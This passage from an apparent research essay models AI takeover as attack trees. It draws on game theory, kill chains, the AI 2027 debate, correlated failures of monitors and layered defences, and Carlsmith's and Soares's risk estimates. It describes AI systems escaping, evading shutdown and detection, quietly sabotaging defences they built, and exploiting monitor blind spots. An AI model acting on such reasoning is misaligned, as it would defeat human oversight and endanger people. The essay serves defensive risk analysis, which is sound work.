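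Defenders could therefore waste their advantage at an AND gate. An AI company might spend little on containment because it expects governments to handle a shutdown, while governments expect the company to prevent any escape. The AI would still have to succeed at every stage, but none would be well defended.

Varian shows that under the weakest-link rule, a system becomes less reliable as more people share responsibility for it, because its reliability depends on whoever finds effort most burdensome. If ten companies each had a model capable of takeover, the least careful company would largely determine whether a model escaped.

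### When the attacker fights back

Clark and Konrad's *Asymmetric Conflict* (2007) added an attacker. In their game, the defender must hold every front, and the attacker needs to win only one. Having many fronts puts the defender at a considerable disadvantage, even if each front is easier to defend than to attack. With some probability, the defender surrenders without making any effort.

*The attack and defense of weakest-link networks* (Kovenock, Roberson and Sheremeta, 2018) gives the full solution. Each side's chance of winning a front equals its share of the total spending there. Suppose there are four fronts, and success is worth five times as much to the defender as to the attacker. In equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing its own spending, the defender outspends the attacker five to one at every front and wins each with probability 5/6. The defender succeeds only if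 it holds all four, which happens with probability (5/6)⁴, or about 48%.

With more fronts, the defender may not fight at all. It is certain to fight only if it values success at least n − 1 times as much as the attacker does, where n is the number of fronts. If both sides value success equally and there are eleven fronts, the defender gives up nine times out of ten. The weakest-link argument's pessimistic conclusion is therefore correct in this game.

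However, the result depends on which side has to win every contest. An AI that needs every stage of its plan to succeed is in the position of Clark and Konrad's defender. If it outspent people five to one at each of four stages, it would still fail more often than not. To get through five stages 90% of the time, it would have to outspend them about 47 to 1 at every stage. People who expect a superintelligence to be overwhelmingly capable may not find that ratio excessive, at least for hacking or persuasion. It is harder to believe for stages that depend on physical equipment, because people start with nearly all of it.

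When Kovenock and colleagues had 96 students play the four-front game, attackers targeted at most one front more than half the time, perhaps because they needed only one success. The solution had predicted that they would spread their spending over all four. Both sides also spent more than predicted.

Takeover plans fall between these two extremes, since there are several complete plans and each has several stages. Kovenock and Roberson (2017) model this mixture in *The Optimal Defense of Networks of Targets*. They measure the defender's exposure by adding 1 for each target whose loss is enough for the attacker to succeed, and 1/n for each group of n targets that the attacker must win together. Ten single-step routes give an exposure of 10, while ten plans with five stages each give 2.

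If success is worth five times as much to the defender as to the attacker, the defender leaves everything undefended half the time when facing the ten single-step routes. Against the ten five-stage plans, it always defends something, and the attacker does not attack 60% of the time. The model assumes that whoever commits more force to a target always wins it, and that no two plans share a target. Takeover plans do share steps, which ought to help the defender further, because holding a shared step stops several plans.

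When the attacker in this model pursues a five-stage plan, it attacks all five targets and ignores the other plans. An earlier model by Kovenock and Roberson (2015) has a similar result for networks in which the attacker wins by cutting connections. The attacker strikes one minimal set of points that is enough to break the network apart. In both models, a rational attacker chooses among complete plans and gains nothing from hitting an isolated weak point.

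### The intruder's dilemma

Computer security specialists use the term "defender's dilemma" for the old saying that attackers have to be right only once, while defenders have to be right every time. Bejtlich (2009), in *Defender's Dilemma vs Intruder's Dilemma*, accepts that on most networks an intruder who gets into one machine can soon reach the others. But he points out that intruders have a dilemma too, because the defender needs to detect only one sign of their presence to start responding. An intrusion leaves more signs as it spreads to more machines, so somebody is more likely to notice it.

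Both dilemmas can be true of the same network because they concern different goals. Getting in is an OR because one weak machine is enough, while remaining unnoticed is an AND because every action has to escape attention. The presentation *Five Lies and a Truth* similarly objects that the defender's dilemma considers only the initial entry, which is a small part of an attack. If an AI had an independent 20% chance of being noticed at each of five stages, it would complete all five unnoticed only about 33% of the time.

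Bejtlich adds that detection depends on how much the defenders can see, which is often outside the security team's control. The METR researcher who fooled Anthropic's monitors took advantage of the fact that they did not cover the researcher's notes. Defenders also have to respond once they detect an intruder, and an AI loses little by being detected if people cannot agree to switch it off.

Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin (2011), in *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense*, turned the same idea into a method at the defence company Lockheed Martin. They borrowed the term "kill chain" from the US military, which uses it for the sequence of finding, fixing, tracking, targeting and engaging an enemy and then assessing the result. It is a chain because a failure at any point interrupts the whole process. Their version for computer intrusions has seven phases:

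1. Reconnaissance: the intruder chooses and studies a target.
2. Weaponisation: the intruder prepares the malicious file.
3. Delivery: the file reaches the target, for example by e-mail.
4. Exploitation: the intruder's code starts to run.
5. Installation: the code gives the intruder a lasting foothold.
6. Command and control: the intruder begins to direct it from outside.
7. Actions on objectives: the intruder does what it came for, such as stealing data.

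Hutchins and colleagues conclude that, contrary to conventional wisdom, attackers have no inherent advantage, because a single countermeasure breaks the chain. They illustrate this with three attempts by one group over seven months. In December the defenders block the delivery and discover a previously unknown exploit. In March the group delivers the same exploit by a new method, which gets past the defences that worked in December, but another countermeasure stops it. By June the defenders have countermeasures at every phase from weaponisation to command and control.

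This favourable picture depends on the defenders improving faster than the attackers, as Hutchins and colleagues say. The attackers in their paper were human teams who reused tools to save money. A superintelligence might easily change everything between attempts, and then the defenders would learn much less from each one.

Critics also doubt that every attack needs all seven phases. Dark Reading's *Deconstructing The Cyber Kill Chain* objects that the model is built around malware and leaves out both insiders and remote intruders who log in without it. It adds that the first three phases mostly happen where defenders cannot act. An insider is already past the stages that keep outsiders away, and so is an AI put to work by its own developer. A worksheet from the training organisation BlueDot Impact applies a kill chain to AI threats, with "capability emergence" as its first phase. Anyone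 who fills it in still has to check whether the attack could skip any of the phases and succeed.

### The exchange over AI 2027

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published in April 2025, has two endings. In the worse one, a misaligned AI called Consensus-1 fills much of the planet with factories, then kills nearly everyone in 2030 with biological weapons and sends drones after the survivors. That July, in *My response to AI 2027*, Vitalik Buterin (2025), co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, accepted the scenario's fast pace for the sake of argument but disputed this ending, objecting that the AI's powers grow enormously while everyone else's defences stay roughly the same.

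Buterin takes the AI's methods one at a time. Against biological attack, he points to filtered and disinfected air, tests that detect infections and new viruses as they appear, and ways to strengthen the immune system. He suggests that better air could reduce the spread of an airborne disease by a factor of 4, immediate warning of infection by 3, and a modest boost to immunity by 1.5. Together these would reduce spread by a factor of 18, enough to stop even measles from spreading.

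He expects software developers to defend against hacking by using highly capable AI tools to find the flaws in their programs before releasing them. He thinks an attacker who alone had such tools would do well for a while, but that defenders have the advantage in the long run. To defend against persuasion, he wants people to have AI advisers that run on their own devices and are loyal to them. Giving these advisers to politicians, civil servants and other important decision-makers might be enough at first.

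Buterin says the biological defences depend on three conditions. The AI must not control everyone responsible for physical security, must not be able to hack all the defences at once, and must not control public debate so thoroughly that nobody tries to defend themselves. The defenders need all three conditions to hold, so the AI only has to break one of them. If each condition independently had a 0.3 chance of failing, the probability that at least one failed would be 0.657, the same as for the three routes to decisive power in the example tree. The defences against hacking and persuasion therefore matter both in their own right and because the biological defences rely on them.

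Buterin mainly disputes premise 2, since he thinks people could defend routes that the scenario treats as open. He also casts some doubt on premise 3. An AI that already holds a powerful position has a lot to lose, so a high chance of partial failure might deter it from attacking.

In *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, Kokotajlo (2025) reposted the essay on the forum LessWrong and replied to it. He agrees that a rival company with an aligned superintelligence could foil any particular strategy, including biological weapons, if it prepared well, but he doubts that such a rival would exist. The leading companies might have merged with their competitors or driven them out of business, and a rival six months behind would probably lose. Even several companies within three months of each other would not reassure him unless at least one had an aligned AI, and he expects alignment work to set a company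 back by more than three months.

Abram Demski, another participant in the LessWrong discussion, objected more generally that a superintelligence would probably choose a better method than any people can think of, so showing that the known methods might fail is not very reassuring. This defends premise 2 by appealing to routes that nobody has listed. Such routes may well exist, but they could still require compute or the ability to survive a shutdown, and the objection gives no reason to think otherwise.

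Demski's other objection was that AIs would build the defences. In *AI 2027* the best AIs are all on the same side, so they could fail to develop whichever technology would stop them, or develop a poor version. This also supports premise 2, and is the more worrying of the two objections because it could apply to every stage. The 12% for the tree with 243 plans depends on the ways being open or closed independently, which they would not be if one AI had built all the defences.

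Tom Davidson replied in the same discussion that people might catch an AI doing this. They could ask it for the 50 most promising defensive projects, ask human experts for their own 50, and see whether the AI had left out a good idea. Kokotajlo thought an omission would convince some of the company's employees that the AI was hostile, but too few to get it shut down. Davidson also thought a six-month lag would matter less than Kokotajlo feared, because physical infrastructure takes years to build.

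Buterin's case therefore depends heavily on people having a second AI they can trust. He argues that if the strongest AI can cover fields with factories by 2030, the second-strongest can install sensors and air filters in buildings. Kokotajlo does not dispute what a trustworthy second AI could do, but he and Buterin disagree about whether the AI industry will produce one, a question an attack tree cannot settle.

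Neither of them disputes premise 1, and in this scenario they have little reason to. By 2030 the AI's developer and the US government trust it, and it has its own factories and robots. Only the OR gate over the routes to decisive power remains, as in the handover version of the example tree, so one undefended route would be enough.

### Destruction instead of control

An AI that wanted destruction might need fewer stages than one that wanted control. If it aimed only to cause a catastrophe and did not care what happened to it afterwards, it could skip maintaining infrastructure. In the example tree, removing that stage raises the probability from 3.9% to 7.9%. The AI might also have to evade shutdown for only a few days. More ambitious destruction would reduce the requirements by less. RAND's list of requirements for human extinction includes the ability to keep operating without human maintainers.

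Destruction of this kind would not be a takeover, and defences against one may do little against the other. Kokotajlo accepts that Buterin's measures might prevent a sudden, complete victory by the AI, but not that they would stop it from winning a war. Even if no AI could hack France's power grid, France would still have to defeat an army of robots and drones built by the American and Chinese economies. Deterrence has the opposite weakness, because the risk that an attack would partly fail may restrain an AI that hopes to rule afterwards, but not one that is indifferent to its own survival.

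## Independent and correlated defences

Most of the totals so far, including the 3.9% for the example tree and the 12% for the tree with 243 plans, assume that the steps are independent. In a real takeover attempt they almost certainly would not be. Without independence, the step probabilities only limit the total to a range, which can be very wide.

### How far the total can move

The first two stages of the example tree are escape (0.5) and compute (0.6). In 100 imagined attempts, the AI would escape in 50 and obtain compute in 60. These add up to 110, so at least 10 attempts must include both successes, and at most 50 can. The AI's chance of doing both is therefore between 0.1 and 0.5, and it is 0.3 if the two stages are independent.

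Mathematicians call these limits the Fréchet bounds. For n steps they are:

| Gate | Lowest possible value | Highest possible value |
|---|---|---|
| AND | sum of the p's minus (n − 1), or 0 if that is negative | smallest p |
| OR | largest p | sum of the p's, or 1 if that is smaller |

Each of the three routes to decisive power has a 0.3 chance of working. The OR gate has a value of 0.3 if all three would work in the same 30 attempts out of 100, and 0.9 if no two would ever work in the same attempt.

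The whole plan cannot be more likely to succeed than its least likely stage, evading shutdown, which has a probability of 0.4. The plan's probability is 0.4 if every other stage succeeds whenever the AI evades shutdown. It could be 0 if the AI escapes only in attempts in which people would later switch it off. The step probabilities in the example tree are therefore compatible with any total from 0 to 0.4.

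The upper bound is useful to defenders because it holds however the stages are related. If the chance of evading shutdown were 1%, the chance of takeover would be at most 1%. Multiplying the probabilities of five moderately unlikely stages may also give 1%, but that figure depends on the stages being independent.

### An AI of unknown strength

One source of correlation is uncertainty about the AI. Suppose a plan has five steps, and the AI succeeds at each with probability 0.9 if it is far ahead of the defenders and 0.1 if it is not. The defenders think these two cases are equally likely, and the steps are independent within each case. Averaged over both cases, each step has a 0.5 chance of success, so an analyst would write 0.5 next to it in the tree.

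If the five steps are stages, multiplying the averages gives 0.5⁵, or 3%. The correct calculation handles the two cases separately:

0.5 × 0.9⁵ + 0.5 × 0.1⁵ = 0.30

If the steps are routes, the OR formula gives 1 − 0.5⁵, or 97%. The correct figure is lower:

1 − (0.5 × 0.1⁵ + 0.5 × 0.9⁵) = 0.70

Each success is evidence that the AI is far ahead. Once it has passed the first stage, the odds that it is far ahead are nine to one, so its chance at the second stage is 0.82 rather than 0.5. By the fifth stage, the chance is 0.9. People who judge each stage separately easily overlook this.

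At the OR gate, the attacker needs another route only after one has failed, and that failure is evidence that the AI is not far ahead. The next route then has only a 0.18 chance of success. Extra routes add little because a strong AI would probably have succeeded with the first, and a weak one will probably fail with all of them. Repeated tries at the same route add little for a similar reason.

Correlation of this kind makes steps succeed together or fail together more often. This helps the attacker at an AND gate, where every step must succeed in the same attempt. It hurts the attacker at an OR gate, where one success is enough, because more attempts end with every step failing.

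The example tree contains both AND and OR gates. Suppose each of its seven step probabilities is 0.2 higher if the AI is strong and 0.2 lower if it is weak, again at even odds, so that the averages stay the same. The chance of decisive power falls from 0.657 to 0.573 because the routes now tend to fail together. But the total chance of takeover rises from 3.9% to 10%, because the correlation helps the AI more at the AND gate than it hurts it at the OR gate. A strong AI takes over 21% of the time and a weak one 0.2%, so the total depends mainly on how likely the AI is to be strong.

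Success at one stage can also make another stage harder, as when an escape sets off a search for the AI, and this can bring the total below 3.9%. Defenders can create this effect deliberately by tightening security everywhere as soon as they detect a breach.

Whether defences should have anything in common also depends on whether the gate is AND or OR. Suppose a government uses AI to advise ministers, run factories and guide weapons, and any supplier's AI has a 10% chance of turning against it. With one supplier, there is a 10% chance that all three systems turn. With an independent supplier for each system, that chance drops to 0.1%, but the chance that at least one system turns rises to 27%. Buying from several suppliers, as Forethought recommends, therefore helps if the AI needs several of the systems, but raises the risk if control of any one would be enough for decisive power.

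### Layers that fail together

Defenders often protect one stage with several layers. For example, an AI company might try to prevent escape with access controls, an automated monitor and a human reviewer. The AI gets through only if every layer fails, so the layers form an AND gate in the attack tree, and correlated failures help the AI.

A common cause is one condition that makes several defences fail together. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) mentions an aircraft that crashed because a single vibration mode affected all three parts of a triply redundant system. AI monitoring may have a common cause too, since every monitor that relies on readable reasoning would get worse at once if models stopped producing it.

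Reliability engineers often describe common causes with the beta-factor model. It assumes that a fraction β of each layer's failures strike all the layers together, and that the rest are independent. If each of n layers fails with probability p, they all fail with a probability of about

βp + ((1 − β)p)ⁿ

For three layers that each fail 10% of the time, with a tenth of the failures shared, the probability that all three fail is 0.01 + 0.09³, or 1.1%. If the layers failed independently, it would be 0.1%. Nearly all of the 1.1% comes from the first term, the shared failures, which does not depend on the number of layers. A fourth layer would lower the probability only to 1.0%, and further layers would not lower it below that. Halving the shared fraction would lower it to 0.6% with just three layers.

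*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) compares independent and perfectly correlated failures for ten layers of defence that each fail 10% of the time. All ten fail together once in ten billion times if the failures are independent, and 10% of the time if they are perfectly correlated. If a tenth of the failures are shared, the beta-factor model gives a 1% chance that all ten layers fail, so even a modest common cause removes most of the benefit expected from independence.

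The model is crude, since a real common cause may disable two layers out of three. It also needs a value for β, which engineers can estimate for pumps and valves from records of past failures, but nobody has such records for defences against AI takeover. The nearest evidence comes from experiments on how often separately made programs and AI models fail together.

### Why separate teams make the same mistakes

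N-version programming applies layered defence to software. Several teams write the same program separately, and the computer runs all the versions and uses the majority answer. This works well only if the teams rarely make the same mistakes.

Knight and Leveson tested that assumption with 27 students at two American universities. Each student wrote a program that uses radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The students were told not to discuss the work with each other, and each program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and checked the results against those of another program that they had good reason to trust.

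Each program was very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on less than 1% of the inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times as many as we would expect if the programs failed independently, and eight failed together on two of those inputs.

The shared faults that Knight and Leveson had analysed all involved programs from both universities, so the failures did not come from copying within one university. In four programs, for example, the student had compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because the computer rounds its numbers. The most experienced real-time programmer made several of the same mistakes as others. Knight and Leveson concluded that N-version programming may be less reliable than the theory predicts, not that it is useless.

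Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already explained how this could happen. Some inputs are harder than others for everyone. Let θ be the proportion of programmers whose programs would fail on a particular input. Two programs chosen at random both fail on that input with probability θ². Averaged over all inputs, this gives

P(both fail) = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

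The variance is zero only if every input is equally hard. Keeping the teams apart does not make their failures independent, because they still face the same hard inputs. The formula also applies to the AI of unknown strength, where the average is 0.5 and the variance is 0.16. Two steps therefore both succeed with probability 0.41, instead of the 0.25 they would have if they were independent.

Eckhardt and Lee show how much this can matter with a hypothetical population of programs. About 99% of the inputs cause no failures, while the hardest inputs cause one in ten programs to fail. On average, a program fails about once in 5,000 inputs. An engineer would need 17 versions to bring the failure rate of a majority vote below one in a billion, whereas five would be enough if the versions failed independently.

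They assume that inputs arrive at random, but an attacker would look for the hardest one. In their illustration, the hardest input raises each program's chance of failure from 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 10. Failure rates from ordinary use are therefore a poor guide to how well defences will hold against an AI that searches for weaknesses they share.

### Programs and answers from AI models

Programs written by AI coding agents also failed together more often than independence predicts, even when the model, the programming language and the software around the model were varied. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, gave the missile specification to agents in 69 combinations of these. Of the resulting programs, 48 passed the 200 tests. Two or more of those 48 failed together on 429 out of a million inputs, compared with the 115 that independence predicts.

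Most of the faulty programs calculated the circle that passes through three points, but the task required the smallest circle that contains them, which is not always the same. Several agents made this mistake, and it occurred in all three programming languages.

Voting still helped. A single program failed on 387 inputs on average, and a majority vote among three failed on 131. But the trios that did fail averaged about 416 failures, close to the maximum of 419. In those cases two programs had made the same common mistake and outvoted the third, so voting removed only the unusual errors.

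A broader study, *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026), found a similar pattern when 12 models wrote programs for 224 problems. A vote among five programs achieved only 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed, and only 24% when all five came from the same model. Changing the model made much more difference than changing the programming language or the wording of the request. The programs were more likely to fail together on extreme inputs, such as the largest a problem allowed, which an attacker would probably try first.

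It is less clear whether better models fail more alike. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) compared 130 models' answers to multiple-choice questions. They grouped the models by accuracy and measured how much more each model's answers agreed with those of similarly accurate models from other developers than their accuracy alone would produce. This excess agreement rose with capability, so the stronger models made more similar mistakes.

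That matters for oversight because developers increasingly use one AI to check another. In the same study, nine AI judges graded written answers as right or wrong without seeing the correct answers. All nine gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, and the effect remained after Goel and colleagues adjusted for the models' accuracy. One Qwen judge marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model had scored higher on the multiple-choice version of the test.

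Nogueira and colleagues, however, found that stronger models' failures were less similar to those of other models. The two results may be compatible, because Goel and colleagues compared models of similar ability, while Nogueira and colleagues compared each model with all the others, including much weaker ones. Writing code also allows many more kinds of mistake than choosing from a list. The comparison between models of similar ability is more relevant to a defender who wants one leading model to watch another, and its result is more worrying.

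Defenders may be able to find out in advance which models will fail together. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) studied 38 models, which form 703 pairs. They collected each model's answers to 100 open-ended prompts and used a file-compression program to estimate how similar each pair's answers were. The program can compress two texts more when it compresses them together if they contain similar patterns. They then tested whether this measure predicted how often two models gave the same wrong answer on ten separate benchmarks.

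More diverse pairs shared fewer failures on all ten benchmarks, but the relationship was weak, with an average rank correlation of −0.216 after adjustment for ability and for similarity of meaning (−1 would be a perfect inverse relationship). The most diverse group of pairs had 48% less shared failure than the least diverse group, but still more than chance would produce. Similarity in the meaning of the answers made almost no difference, so a defender can't judge whether two models are independent by whether they seem to have different opinions. Tieman and Markou did not test whether a team built from the more diverse models would be more reliable.

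These studies all used programming tasks or test questions, and none of the models was trying to get past a defence, so their figures cannot give a value of β for a takeover tree. The findings still make independence a poor default assumption for defences built from similar AI models.

### Alignment techniques with the same weaknesses

Developers also combine several techniques for giving AI systems the goals they intend, hoping that one will work where another fails. Dung and Mai examined which of seven conditions could make each of seven such techniques fail. Their analysis was theoretical, based on published research and their own judgement.

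The three cheap techniques shared the most weaknesses. In the first, people rate a model's answers and the developer trains the model on the ratings. In the second, another AI does the rating. In the third, a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model. Five of the seven conditions could each defeat all three. For example, a model might learn early in training to fake good behaviour, or checking an answer might be about as hard as producing it. A developer who uses all three therefore has fewer independent defences than it seems.

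Two of the other techniques share fewer of these weaknesses but have a higher "safety tax", which is the extra expense and any lost performance that come with making a system safe. One is to build an AI that explains and predicts but does not pursue goals. The other is to have a person break each task into smaller parts for weaker AIs, then train a stronger AI on the combined result. A high safety tax gives companies a reason to choose something less safe, so Dung and Mai count unwillingness to accept it as a separate weakness.

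They see more promise in combining debate, in which two AIs argue in front of a human judge, with representation engineering, in which researchers find and alter the internal activity that corresponds to a concept such as honesty. Debate could expose a deceptive model that representation engineering might miss. Representation engineering, unlike debate, does not depend on the two AIs refusing to collude. The only weakness both clearly share is that a model might behave well in training and dangerously in new situations, which only the AI without goals avoids.

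Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory, and parts of it are shaky. In their summary table, for instance, they mark the task-splitting technique as not prone to deception or collusion, but in the text they write that it may be prone to both. They also don't estimate how likely any of the seven conditions is, and a single likely condition that defeats every technique would matter more than several unlikely ones.

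### Defences that an AI builds

The most serious common cause of failure would be an AI that had built all the defences. Abram Demski raised this possibility in the discussion of *AI 2027*, and it is becoming less hypothetical as AI does more of the work of writing and securing software. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) considers what happens when models from the same family write a program, protect it and test it for weaknesses.

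Ghanem applies Eckhardt and Lee's reasoning to a builder and a checker. If the two fail independently, the chance that the builder makes a flaw and the checker misses it is the product of their failure rates. The chance is higher if the same situations are hard for both. Models with the same training may also classify the same bad code as normal, so the checker tends to miss the flaws that the builder tends to make.

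A developer can measure how far a checker's failures are correlated with the builder's by planting flaws from an unrelated source and comparing how often the checker misses them with how often it misses the builder's own. Suppose the builder makes a flaw in 10% of its programs, and the checker misses 10% of the planted flaws but 50% of the builder's. If the two failed independently, 1% of programs would get through with a flaw, but the true figure is 5%. Ghanem hypothesises that builder, protector and tester would all fail together.

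This test is designed for honest mistakes, but a misaligned AI could deliberately leave gaps at every stage of a plan it intended to carry out later, and behave perfectly during testing. Suppose there is a 10% chance that such an AI built all the defences and left itself a way through every stage. If the example tree's 3.9% applies in the remaining cases, the total is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.039, or about 14%. Most of that risk comes from the common cause, and the separate step probabilities add only about 3.5 percentage points.

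### What independence costs

The simplest way to make defences more independent is to use models from different developers. The coding experiments suggest that this helps somewhat, but having different developers is weak evidence of independence because they train on much of the same public text and code. Writing several versions of a program also used to be expensive. *Reliability via N-version programming* (Shape of Code, 2026) notes that N versions cost roughly N times as much as one, though language models have made each version far cheaper.

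Tools that work in a completely different way offer more. A mathematical proof that a program never reads forbidden memory does not depend on what a language model considers normal code. Ghanem prefers such tools wherever they exist. Their weakness is coverage, since a proof establishes only the property someone chose to state. If the specification permits something dangerous, every tool that checks against it will let it through.

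Human reviewers have different blind spots from AI models, but they can easily lose that advantage. Ghanem cites an experiment in which people who used an AI assistant wrote less secure code and were more confident that it was secure. Reviewers who see the AI's verdict first may adopt it. Asking them to reach their own judgement before seeing it keeps the two checks more independent, but slows decisions and requires more paid hours.

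Thorough testing can make defences less independent. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines how debugging makes each version of a program more reliable but may also make the versions more alike. Similarly, if developers test every layer of AI security against the same set of attacks and fix the flaws they find, the attacks that still work may be the ones missing from the set, and these could defeat every layer.

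A defender may therefore do better with a layer that is worse on its own. Suppose the first layer lets through 10% of attacks. If a second layer lets through only 5%, but all of those also get past the first, the two together let through 5%. If the second layer instead lets through 30%, independently of the first, the two together let through 3%. For this reason, Dung and Mai suggest that researchers should often favour techniques that fail in unusual ways over more reliable techniques that fail in the usual ones. The best case is a pair of layers whose weaknesses never overlap, which is better than independence because no attack gets past both.

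Proving that layers are independent is much harder than making them different. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming independence when failure rates are extremely low. Three layers that each fail once in a thousand times would all fail together once in a billion times if they were independent, and nobody could run enough trials to check. Defenders can realistically test how often each layer fails by itself. The Fréchet bound then guarantees that all three fail together at most once in a thousand times, provided that the tests included attacks as good as the AI's.

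## Errors in estimating long chains and long lists

Suppose an analyst who knows nothing about a plan assigns a probability of 0.5 to each of its six parts. The plan's probability of success is 1.6% if an AND gate joins the parts and 98.4% if an OR gate does. The analyst has no evidence in either case, so only the gate accounts for the difference. Real analysts know more than this, but when they are unsure about many parts at once, a long chain of stages lowers their overall estimate and a long list of routes raises it.

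The article *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* calls AND models of a disaster "conjunctive" and OR models "disjunctive". Its examples are Joseph Carlsmith's and Nate Soares's models of the danger from misaligned AI. Carlsmith estimated the risk at about 5%, and Soares estimated it at more than 90%.

### Carlsmith's six premises

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Carlsmith estimated the chance that, by 2070, power-seeking AI will cause an existential catastrophe, meaning an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures open to humanity. The argument concerns AI systems that make and carry out plans, understand what they could gain from power over people, and outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power. It has six premises, and Carlsmith estimated the probability of each assuming the earlier ones were true.

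| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that would not seek power are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
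| This permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

An attack tree for a takeover plan mainly covers the step from great damage to disempowerment, which Carlsmith put at 40%. That estimate covers everything that all such systems might try over decades, after some of them have done enormous harm, so it is not comparable with the example tree's 3.9%.

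Carlsmith's original overall estimate was 5%, but using low or high figures for the premises gave results from about 1% to 40%. His central estimate also moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and the considerations on his mind. In May 2022 he raised the overall estimate to more than 10%.

The forecaster Eli Lifland, in *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, used the same figures as Carlsmith for whether such systems will be possible and whether disempowerment would be a catastrophe. Lifland gave the four premises in between 90%, 75%, 90% and 80%. None of these is more than double Carlsmith's figure, but the product of all six is 30%, nearly six times Carlsmith's.

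Lifland also thought that the wording of the premises led readers to give estimates that were too low. It encourages them to picture one AI system and ask whether it would disempower humanity, but to avoid that outcome, the world has to reach a state in which no developer deploys such a system. Suppose each of ten developers has an independent 10% chance of deploying a system that does a trillion dollars of damage. The chance that at least one does so is 65%, the same as Carlsmith's figure, and with thirty developers it is 96%. A reader who pictures a single developer might answer 10%. Carlsmith agreed that reaching such a state was important, but thought that estimating the chance of a good future more broadly would bring in too many other issues, such as people misusing aligned AI.

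### Soares's list of things that must go right

Soares, of MIRI, published the disjunctive model in 2022. It lists sixteen conditions for humanity's survival, grouped into the state of the world, the technical work of aligning AI, and the organisations that build it. For example, researchers must notice every lethal problem early enough to solve it, and the organisation must be able to tell a real solution from a fake one under great pressure. Soares thinks failure on any one of many of these conditions would probably be enough for ruin, although he allows that success on some could make up for failure on others.

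These are ways for humanity to fail, not steps in an AI's plan. None of the sixteen covers whether a misaligned AI could obtain compute, survive a search or keep the power stations going. Once the AI is running, the model treats its victory as close to certain, which assumes most of what a takeover tree is meant to examine. Soares's OR gate therefore doesn't justify putting an OR at the top of the AI's plan.

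When any one failure would be fatal (an OR), survival requires every condition for success to hold (an AND). If all sixteen conditions were necessary and each independently had a 0.9 chance of holding, humanity would have a 19% chance of surviving. Someone could object that the conditions are correlated or that some are optional, and the same objections could be made to a very low estimate of takeover.

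Soares accepts that the problems are correlated, mainly through humanity's general competence, because a world that solved one would be more likely to solve the others. So he cannot put the chance of survival below the chance that he is wrong about that competence, however many problems he lists. He thinks this chance is small, and cites the US government's early response to COVID-19 as evidence.

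### The multiple-stage fallacy

*The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, by MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky, is the best-known warning about long chains. It criticised an August 2015 forecast by the statistician Nate Silver, who listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave Trump a 50% chance of passing each stage, and so about a 2% chance of winning the nomination. By the time Yudkowsky wrote, Trump had passed four of the stages. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the other two, but prediction markets put it at 74%.

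Yudkowsky identifies three errors behind such estimates. One is failing to make each stage's probability conditional on success in the earlier ones. A candidate who has won four stages is probably stronger than the forecaster thought, so the forecaster should raise the probabilities for the remaining stages. This is hard to do in advance, because imagining a surprise changes people's minds less than seeing it happen.

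Suppose an AI has escaped and still has eight stages to pass. An analyst who judges each in isolation gives it 0.7, and calculates

0.7⁸ = 0.06

If the right figure for each stage, given the escape and every success since, is 0.9, the answer is

0.9⁸ = 0.43

Each of the analyst's figures is only about a fifth too low, but the total is too low by a factor of more than seven.

People also overlook alternative ways past a stage. If each of the eight stages has a 0.7 chance of success by the method the analyst considered, and a second, independent method is just as likely to work, the chance of passing each stage is 0.91. The AI then gets through all eight 47% of the time. Even an analyst who conditions perfectly can make this error, and it can be as large as the error from failing to condition.

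Yudkowsky also argues that people avoid extreme probabilities, particularly if they have read about overconfidence. A determined sceptic can therefore make almost anything look unlikely by listing more stages. *Generalization and the Multiple Stage Fallacy*, an online dialogue between two invented characters, illustrates this with a claim whose correct probability is 0.9. If the claim is divided into 24 parts and readers give each part 0.95, the product is only 0.29. To reach 0.9, they would have to give each part about 0.996, which few people would feel comfortable doing.

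Dividing a stage can lower the total for the example tree in the same way. Upkeep of infrastructure has a probability of 0.5. Suppose an analyst divides it into five necessary tasks, such as supplying fuel and replacing chips, and is unwilling to assign any of them a probability above 0.8. At 0.8 each, their product is 0.33, and the estimated chance of takeover falls from 3.9% to 2.6%, even though the analyst has no new information about infrastructure.

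### The chain rule still holds

Yudkowsky goes too far in recommending against this style of reasoning altogether. As a commenter on the dialogue points out, the chain rule is true, and the mistakes come from how people use it. Some things do require many stages, and a person who estimates the overall probability directly can fail to notice how many.

Yudkowsky also criticized Jeff Kaufman's estimate of whether cryonics would work, meaning whether future technology could revive people preserved at very low temperatures. Kaufman (2016), in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, replied that he had conditioned each stage on the ones before it, and had said so in a footnote. He also said that he saw no significant alternative path and had wanted cryonics to work. He admitted that an earlier version made one of the errors, because it included so many categories of "other" problems that they added up to a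 75% chance of failure.

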